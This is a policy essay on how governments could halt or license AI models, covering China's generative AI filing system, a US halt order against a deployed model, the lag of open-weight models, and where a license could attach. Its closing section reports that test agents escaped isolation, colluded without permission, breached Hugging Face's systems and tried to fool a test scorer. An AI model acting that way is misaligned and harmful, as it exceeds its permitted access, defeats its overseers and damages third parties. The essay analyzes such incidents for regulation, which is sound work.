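| What officials check | Whether the documents are complete | The security assessment and the model's answers | Mainly which filed model the application uses |

The CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of October 31 in its November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these are not counts of models or companies. The CAC can evidently handle many filings, but it does not appear to publish refusals, so outsiders can't calculate how often applicants fail.

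### One chatbot's route to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public. It applies through the CAC's office in Zhejiang province. It usually submits an application form, a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the instructions given to the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national CAC. Officials can also test the model with their own questions.

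The company bases its self-assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard sets requirements for training data, the model and safety measures. One annex lists the main risks in training data and generated content, and another describes how to test for them.

The standard's predecessor, a technical document issued in February 2024, shows how such tests work. It called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy. Testers drew at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. A second bank held at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A third held at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model could refuse no more than 5%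 of those sampled. This last test catches developers that make a model safe by having it avoid every question about a subject such as Chinese history.

Jia Kai, who studies AI governance at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, noted that the 2024 document was not binding and that its effect depended on how regulators and companies used it. The 2025 standard is also formally voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates. But a company that needs the CAC to accept its filing has little reason to choose different tests.

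The process usually takes several months, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for the CAC. Algorithm filing is more predictable because, under Article 25 of the 2022 rules, officials have 30 working days to accept a complete set of documents or reject an incomplete one with reasons.

Once the CAC accepts the service filing, it publishes details such as the names of the service and the company behind it, but not the test results. The company must display the model's name and filing number in the product or on its details page. If a startup uses the chatbot's API to build a homework helper, it registers with the local CAC office and displays either the filed model's number or its own.

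### When operating without a filing is unlawful

Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, generally only statutes, regulations of the State Council (the central government's cabinet) and certain local rules can create licenses. The CAC and other ministries issued the 2022 rules and the Interim Measures on their own authority, so neither could create a license. Under Article 23 of the Measures, which covers licenses separately, a provider must obtain any license that a statute or State Council regulation requires for a generative AI service. A Chinese filing might well count as a license under the broader definition in the American Administrative Procedure Act.

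A company can lawfully launch a covered algorithm before filing, since Article 24 of the 2022 rules gives it ten working days after launch to file. A company that misses the deadline breaks the rules, but they contain no general ban on unfiled algorithms. By contrast, Article 5 of China's filing rules for noncommercial websites forbids anyone to run such a website in China without a filing.

The law is less clear for generative AI services. Article 17 of the Measures refers to the state's existing rules on security assessments. A 2018 regulation requires a provider to submit its assessment report before launching a new service of this kind, so a company that launches a chatbot without one is probably breaking the law from the first day. But the Measures do not expressly forbid a company to operate before the CAC accepts its filing.

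Under Article 31 of the 2022 rules, officials ordinarily warn a company that fails to file an algorithm and give it a deadline to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. Article 21 of the Measures first applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide none, officials can issue a warning and a correction order, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

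Under Article 20, if a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells other bodies to take technical measures against it. In practice, this can mean blocking the service.

### When officials can cancel a filing

Under Article 33 of the 2022 rules, officials must revoke an algorithm filing that the provider obtained by concealing facts or submitting false documents. In serious cases they can also suspend updates and impose the same fine as for failing to file. American regulators have a similar power over reactor licenses. But Article 33 does not let officials revoke a filing because the product proves dangerous.

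Under the other route in Article 33, officials cancel a provider's filing after they have closed its website or revoked its business license for a serious violation. The cancellation only updates the register, because officials have already used another power to stop the service. By contrast, the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate in order to ground the aircraft.

On paper, the power to cancel a Chinese filing therefore gives officials little power to halt a service. A provider that lost its algorithm filing would be in the same position as one that had failed to file, and officials might still have to issue a warning and a correction order. They could stop a chatbot faster by treating the case as serious and suspending the service under Article 21 of the Measures, without having to cancel anything first. In 2024, for example, a district office in Chongqing suspended the text-generating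 function of an AI writing website for 15 days because it had produced banned content.

### Enforcement through app stores

App stores give the filing much more force than the penalties do. On July 31, 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun. The operator told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry. Those apps lacked a license, but a store can check for a filing number just as easily.

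The CAC made missing filings the first target of its 2026 campaign. In July the CAC (2026) announced that Huawei's app store had added a special check for generative AI filings and that local offices had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the campaign's first phase. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reported that officials had "removed" all these products, but the Chinese verb, *chuzhi*, can also cover milder measures. The campaign also targeted poor content filters, unsafe training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, and the CAC gave no breakdown by violation, so nobody outside the agency can tell how many products it stopped for lack of a filing.

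An app store can remove a product without a fine, a hearing or a court case, which immediately cuts the developer off from new customers there. This gives the CAC something close to the power to revoke a permission, although private companies carry out the removals. Removal works less well against a service that people reach through a website or an API.

### The July 2026 rules on human-like services

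On July 15, 2026, China brought in rules for AI services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. According to Xinhua, the banned conduct includes encouraging self-harm, manipulating users into unreasonable decisions and making them emotionally dependent. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

A provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when it launches such a service or adds human-like features. It must do so again if new technology changes the service significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能* (2026). Customer service, work assistants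 and educational tools are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

Three of China's largest technology companies withdrew features around that date. Tencent's Yuanbao app dropped its AI agents on June 30. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, whose users could create agents with their own personalities, announced they would do the same on July 15. Reporters from Beijing News could still use recommended agents in both apps that afternoon, but by evening Doubao's agent tab was gone. ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where they could still create companions.

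No official appears to have ordered these withdrawals. Doubao attributed its decision to a "product adjustment", and one industry observer told Global Times that the companies may also have wanted to spend less on an unprofitable business (*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). But Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Song and Wen (2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地*) that the main reasons were the cost of complying with the rules and uncertainty about the risks, since nobody could say exactly when a conversation became emotional interaction.

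The companies withdrew practical tools as well as companions, even though the rules exempt many such tools. A vague requirement can stop more products than regulators intended. Of the 133 services that completed national filing in September and October, the CAC identified only one as human-like.

### Whether filing is approval in practice

Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of an algorithm filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, writes that this dispute has made the filing system harder to implement. Liu argues that a filing should count as an administrative "factual" act, in which officials record information without granting or removing a right. On that view, a provider's right to operate does not depend on the filing, so losing the filing would not take that right away.

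Liu's classification fits algorithm filing fairly well, because officials check only that the documents are complete, and the provider may already have launched. It fits generative AI filing less well, because the provider submits test results and waits for the CAC to accept them. Xue's account of the human-like rules describes something closer to licensing. He expects companies that can meet the state's requirements to enter the business and others to hold back, though he was not discussing the legal status of a filing.

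Apple's experience also suggests that filing works as a form of approval. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, reached American users in October 2024. Its Chinese phone version completed filing only in July 2026, along with Samsung's and five others, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. In November, Yicai (2026) reported that Apple had completed the procedure for tablets and laptops. The delay may have had other causes, including Apple's need for a Chinese partner. But Apple would have had little reason to get each kind of device cleared if filing were only a notice.

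A new chatbot therefore seems to need "approval in practice" to reach the Chinese public. This approval lacks some of the protections of a formal license, such as a deadline for the decision. A national statute could create a formal license, and in July China's main planning agency announced it would speed up work on an AI law.

### Research, internal use and published weights

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin, also of Han Kun, wrote that officials added it after public comments and that it greatly reduced the burden on developers. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for months without a filing. If its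 agents broke into another company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the CAC would have no filing to cancel and would need to rely on other laws.

The tests are also a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, because they mainly cover what a model writes in answer to a question. A model that refused the right political questions might pass even if it could disable a hospital network when connected to certain tools. Article 19 of the Measures lets officials demand that a provider explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. That would give them better evidence than the filing does, but only about services the rules already cover.

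The Measures cover anyone who provides a generative AI service to the public, including through an API, but a developer that only publishes a model's weights may not be providing a service. The CAC evidently thinks it has some authority over open models, since HK01 reported that its campaign also targeted weak safety management of open-source models. Canceling a filing would not disable copies already downloaded, in China or abroad. The campaign's July results mention nine open-source datasets that officials had taken down, but no open-weight models.

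## Whether a halt can reach every copy

Officials can stop a model that its developer offers only through an API more completely than they can ground a fleet of aircraft, because users never receive a copy of the model. A common objection to halt orders, that a model is a file and nobody can recall every copy of a file, therefore applies mainly to open-weight models.

### One company and 59 operators

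A developer can shut down a model it serves through an API within hours. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's June 12 letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the suspension on its status page at about 8:50 p.m., judging by the time recorded by IsDown, a site that monitors online services. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

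Shutting the models down may have taken less time than the dispute that came first. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had phoned at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued, and kept both models up until it had a binding order.

Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 required far more people to act. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) counted 387 of the aircraft worldwide, flown by 59 operators in more than 30 countries. Only 74, about 19%, were on the American register, so foreign regulators had to ground the rest. China grounded its fleet on March 11, the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed on March 12. According to the log in Flightradar24's *Airlines and regulators ground 737 MAX in wake of Ethiopian Airlines crash* (2019), Boeing recommended suspending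 the global fleet, which it put at 371 aircraft, nine minutes before the FAA's statement.

Comparing five hours with three days is a little unfair to aviation, because regulators spent most of the three days deciding whether to act. A better comparison is the number of parties that had to obey. One American agency wrote to one American company, and use of the two AI models stopped in every country. The FAA had no such power over the 313 aircraft registered abroad.

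### What an order to the developer can miss

Customers could also use Fable 5 through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud service told its users that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Amazon had good reason to cooperate, since its own researchers had reported the jailbreak. An order addressed only to the developer might not cover a reseller that refused, so a halt law would work better if it also bound anyone who hosts the model.

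Theft is a harder problem, because a thief who copied the weights before the halt could keep running the model despite any order to the developer. Officials can therefore stop an API model completely only if the developer has kept its weights secure.

The developer could also keep using a halted model internally, as the June order allowed Anthropic's American staff to do. Flight-tracking sites show whether a grounded airliner has taken off, but outsiders can't see what a company runs on its own servers. To enforce a halt on internal use under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would probably need inspectors who could read the developer's logs.

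A fast halt also gives customers no time to prepare. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail on services that had adopted the model. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reported that Netlify, a web host that passes its customers' requests to AI models, posted a notice that requests to Fable 5 were failing. The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Halting a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive. Officials might then want a wind-down period, like the 90 days or so doctors had to take patients off phenformin.

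The R Street Institute also warned that by cutting off foreign users without explanation, the government had signaled that dependence on American platforms is a "strategic liability" and had given other countries a reason to look for alternatives. Within days, the Chinese developer Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, a capable model whose weights anyone could download.

### What changes when the weights are public

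A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards on copies already in use or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can remove the safeguards built into the model, pass copies on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

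A downloaded AI model differs from older products because it never runs out and each holder can make new copies. When a drug is suspended, the manufacturer makes no more, and patients eventually finish the pills already sold.

Criminals already use open models. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). An order telling DeepSeek to stop would not have affected hackers who ran the model on their own computers.

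### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual estimates are that an open model matches a closed model's level of ability within months of the closed model reaching it. Officials who halted a dangerous closed model would therefore probably have months, rather than years, before the same capability became freely available.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. In July AISI reported lags of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested two leading open models on 70 separate tasks and in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did its own comparison for GLM-5.2.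 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure, from October.

| Measured by | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
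| AISI, July | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may be too low. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI's headline range leaves out this result, but AISI considers its network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If so, Epoch's four months might be closer to eight.

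A short lag also doesn't mean that open models are nearly as good as the newest closed ones. A blogger, yaroslavvb (2026), calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Fable 5 scored 60. The difference was also large in July, when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did.

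### What a four-month lag allows

Suppose a developer releases a closed model in month 0, officials halt it permanently in month *h*, and somebody publishes an equally capable open model in month *L*. The public goes without the capability only from month *h* to month *L*, so the halt prevents at most *L* − *h* months of wide access.

If the lag *L* is four months and officials act within three days, as they did in June, they gain almost four months. If they spend three months gathering evidence first, they gain one month, and if they spend four, they gain nothing. With a lag of seven months, they would still gain four months after a three-month investigation.

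The June case allows a rough check of the four-month lag. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so with that lag an open model would have matched it by about October 9. On October 16 Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, in April at the latest. A lasting halt in June would therefore have delayed open access to the most advanced hacking abilities by more than four months.

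The halt may have gained nothing against the particular flaw that worried the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it illustrates the arithmetic's assumption that no other available model already has the capability. If a rival's closed model has it, the halt gains even less time than the lag.

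Another assumption, now less certain, is that someone will keep publishing the weights of near-frontier models at the usual pace. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April.

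The calculation also assumes that the open developer does not depend on the halted model. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If open developers learn from closed models' answers, an early halt would slow them too, and could give officials more time than the usual lag.

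The open model that arrives in month *L* may also be more dangerous than the closed one officials halted. Fable 5 came with filters and monitoring, and an open equivalent would have neither. If a closed model's safeguards work, halting it mostly takes the capability away from honest users, while criminals get an unguarded version about when they would have anyway. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to repair their systems using the best closed models. A total halt would waste some of that time, so the June 26 exemption, which let named organizations use Mythos 5 again, was a better approach.

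This arithmetic does not apply when the danger comes from one model's behavior. The FAA grounded the DC-10 because its engine mountings cracked, and it did not matter that other companies sold similar airliners. If a model keeps breaking out of its test environment, stopping it removes that hazard even if an equally capable open model appears the next day, provided the open model behaves better.

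### Stopping some of the copies

Once weights are public, officials can still make them harder to get or run. They could order hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove the files, which would stop casual users from finding them. Removal would not affect people who already had copies or could download them from a site abroad.

Cloud providers are a more useful target because many customers use open models through them and never download the weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can run open models for others. Ordering such companies to stop running a model could end much of its ordinary commercial use in the United States within hours. But a customer can rent bare chips and load the weights without telling the provider which model they belong to, and foreign providers could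 ignore the order.

The largest models need expensive hardware, which further limits who can run a copy. A model with two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least eleven data-center chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to six. Few people own such equipment, and officials could watch the data centers that have it. But renting it is cheap. AISI estimated that one long run at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The hardware barrier is also short-lived. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

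Governments could also forbid people to use a particular open model. Banks, hospitals and public bodies would mostly obey, which would help if the danger came from careless use or a hidden defect. A ban would do little to deter someone planning a crime. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) is more hopeful about controls after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

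Together, these measures could keep a model from many ordinary users and make it more expensive for others to use. They are least effective against a capable criminal group or a foreign government, which can store the model file and buy or rent the chips to run it.

### Deciding before publication

An official who wrongly lets a developer launch an API model can correct the mistake the same evening, but no later order can correct it once the developer has published the weights. Delaying a harmless open model makes its users wait some weeks or months, while publishing a dangerous one is permanent. This difference is the strongest argument for requiring permission in advance, and it applies much more to publishing weights than to selling access.

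Two releases in the summer of 2026 show how such a review might fit into a release schedule. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on hosted servers from July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two government institutes issued their assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it completed all 32 steps in the simulated network in one of ten attempts. The institutes had no power to delay a Chinese company's release.

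In August, Z.ai announced that it would voluntarily hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* reported that Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days early. Two months later, Epoch AI reported that the model could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The model evidently still had serious hacking abilities after the delay, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

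Opponents answer that licensing would be futile. Chinese laboratories already supply most of the open models that developers build on, according to the Manhattan Institute, and an American license requirement would not bind them. Americans could still download those models' weights, and the main effect of licensing might be to discourage American companies from publishing their own.

This objection would be much weaker if China also reviewed models before publication. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes controls that the Chinese government proposed in October on exports of the core technology of advanced models. The thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The restrictions would not cover access through APIs and apps. A Chinese developer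 might then need permission to publish its best weights abroad but not to serve foreign customers, almost the reverse of the American order in June. Public consultation ended on November 15, and the final rules could be narrower. The Chinese government would also judge exports by China's interests, which may differ from the safety of people elsewhere.

The other main objection is that licensing would harm open research. AISI stresses the risks of open models but also says they let organizations keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among other benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access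 to open-weight AI models*).

Congress could protect most of this research by requiring permission only for the few most capable models. The threshold would have to rise as those capabilities spread, or the license would soon cover models that anyone could already download from abroad. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more American open models, also proposes a check before publication. Laboratories that receive protection from antitrust law would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. A licensing law, by contrast, would bar every developer from publishing a covered model without permission, even those that had never asked for antitrust protection.

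## What an AI license would attach to

An airline flight normally depends on five kinds of license, covering the aircraft's design, its production, the individual aircraft, the airline and the pilots. The FAA can act against whichever one has the problem. Suspending the DC-10's type certificate, which is the design license, grounded the DC-10 at every American airline. In June 1996, a month after one of its aircraft crashed in Florida, ValuJet agreed with the FAA to stop flying while it corrected its maintenance. Other airlines kept flying the same type of aircraft. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production but let existing aircraft return to service once mechanics had inspected them.

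An AI license could attach to the model, the developer, the training run or the data center. The choice would determine how much has to stop when officials suspend the license, and which dangers the license would not cover.

### The model

A license for each model would resemble a type certificate. *Certified Safe* proposes such a license, and most of the bills that require a review before release also apply to individual models. Suspending the license would stop one model for all its users and leave the developer's other models running. Mark and Scher discuss separate permissions for training a model, releasing its weights and offering API access. A regulator could then let a developer sell access to a model but not publish its weights.

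The main difficulty is deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers often fine-tune an existing model (train it further for a particular purpose), combine it with others or connect it to new software. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that counting every small change as creating a new model would be unworkable, but a looser definition could easily miss the changes that matter.

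The FAA divides design changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to the certificate of a design that first flew in 1967, so it didn't have to certify a whole new aircraft. But the changes included the flight-control system that played a central part in both crashes.

Changes to an AI model are harder to sort. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model would break into computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A license for the weights alone would therefore miss much of what makes a model safe or dangerous. The license would have to cover the safeguards too, and removing one would have to count as a major change.

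Some dangers don't come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a review alone, but the two together could be dangerous. A developer could also let a foreign government steal its training methods, and no model license would cover that.

### The developer

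Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI companies. They compare the industry with finance, where products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug separately. A widely used AI system is closer to a financial product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on how well the developer guards against attacks.

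Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They expect a spending threshold to need changing less often than one based on a model's technical features. It would also exempt startups. They describe their proposal as exploratory and don't call for licensing, but they think the same threshold could support anything from disclosure duties to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

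The nearest licensing precedent is a bank charter, which Representative Jayapal's framework copies. Revoking a charter closes the whole business. If an AI developer lost a similar license over a problem with a new model, it would also have to switch off older models that hospitals and companies rely on, so officials might hesitate to revoke the license.

Bank regulators usually choose something milder than closing a bank. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its controls. The bank stayed open, and the restriction lasted until 2025. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from starting new training runs until it fixed its monitoring.

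A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test addresses this by counting the income of companies under common control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take a different objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a license for the largest companies would miss those developers. The group they have in mind contains only five to ten American firms, and they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

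### The training run

A reactor builder has traditionally needed one permission to construct a plant and another to run it. A license for a training run, such as the training authorization in *Certified Safe*, would resemble the construction permit.

Suspending such a license during training would be the earliest chance to stop a dangerous model, but developers save copies of the weights throughout a run and could still use them after training stopped. The license would therefore need conditions on storing and using those copies. It would do nothing about older models or new ways of using them.

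The usual proposal for deciding which training runs would need a license is a compute threshold, often 10^26 operations. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate the computation before the run begins, when there is no finished model to test. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators could also track the resources companies were gathering and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. That worked best while most progress came from larger pretraining runs, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo saw increasing evidence in early 2025 that this period was ending.

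A fixed threshold becomes outdated partly because developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months per halving, developers could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computation, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. Across the full range, they would need between about a third and a twenty-eighth. The estimate used models from 2012 to 2023, so the present rate may differ. But a threshold that covers only the most dangerous models when Congress passes a law could soon miss new models that are equally dangerous.

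The threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed 10^26 operations, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Lowering the threshold to catch efficient models would further increase the number of harmless models it covers.

Whether a developer needs a license can also depend on which computation the law counts besides pretraining. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning once used about 1% of a model's training computation. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share at 10% to 20% and many expected it to grow. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If the law doesn't count the operations used to generate data, the total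 falls to 9.5 × 10^25 and the developer needs no license. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed runs that a developer restarts and training that continues while a model is in use.

Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training, by giving it more computation for each problem. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. More recently, OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. It described the internal model behind most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, so a compute threshold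 would probably have treated the two models alike.

Congress could instead require a license for any model with a dangerous capability. That would target the risk more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a developer could then avoid the rules by not looking for such capabilities. Researchers also disagree about how to measure many of them, and a capability may not be apparent until training has finished. So a compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers must talk to the regulator, though it is a poor test of which models are dangerous.

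### The data center

Licensing the places where models are trained and run would allow the broadest halt. A reactor's operating license is the precedent, since it attaches to a particular plant. Because advanced chips are expensive and large data centers are hard to hide, officials could find most of the facilities that need a license without relying on developers to identify themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to monitor large groups of AI chips.

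In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing providers. The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. It defined a covered data center as one with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the same figure President Biden used in his 2023 order requiring companies to report large computing clusters.

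A data center of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of full speed the same work would take about 29 days. A center a quarter as large, which wouldn't meet the definition, could do it in about four months. A developer could avoid the license by training more slowly in a smaller center or by dividing the work among several sites. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so smaller data centers could also keep a model in service after a halt order.

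At the sites a data center license did cover, a suspension would also stop unrelated work. A reactor serves essentially one purpose, whereas a data center may train one company's model while it processes another company's payroll. The license holder might also be a cloud provider that doesn't know what its customers are running. Officials could reduce the damage by ordering the provider to cut off one customer or one kind of work, but they would then need good information about that customer, which a developer license would supply more directly.

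American politicians are paying a lot of attention to data centers, but mostly for other reasons. The bills that Crowell & Moring describe concern energy, water, construction permits and costs to electricity customers. In November 2026, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. A local government could use such a measure to block construction, but would not learn from it which models a finished center was running.

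### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Many had been given impossible tasks.

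OpenAI traced the first unauthorized message between agents to a training run on May 12. By late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules. On July 5, the company opened a security case because the agents' activity had caused an outage, but the leaders handling the case did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing, and by July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

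Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. Most of the evidence about those warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI for six days in all, and they looked mainly at July 7 to 13.

There was no license to suspend. The table shows the effect each kind of license might have had if Congress had created it beforehand and an agency could suspend it in an emergency.

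| License | What OpenAI might have breached | What a suspension would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of a model | Nothing, for the internal model | Nothing in the test |
| Model, including internal testing | A condition that tests stay isolated | Tests of the internal model, but not of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Developer | A duty to monitor agents and act on warnings | Anything from hacking tests to the whole business |
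| Training run | A condition that training stay isolated, from May | Further training, but not tests of saved copies |
| Data center | A site rule on isolating dangerous work, if the operator had to enforce it | All work at the site, or OpenAI's share of it |

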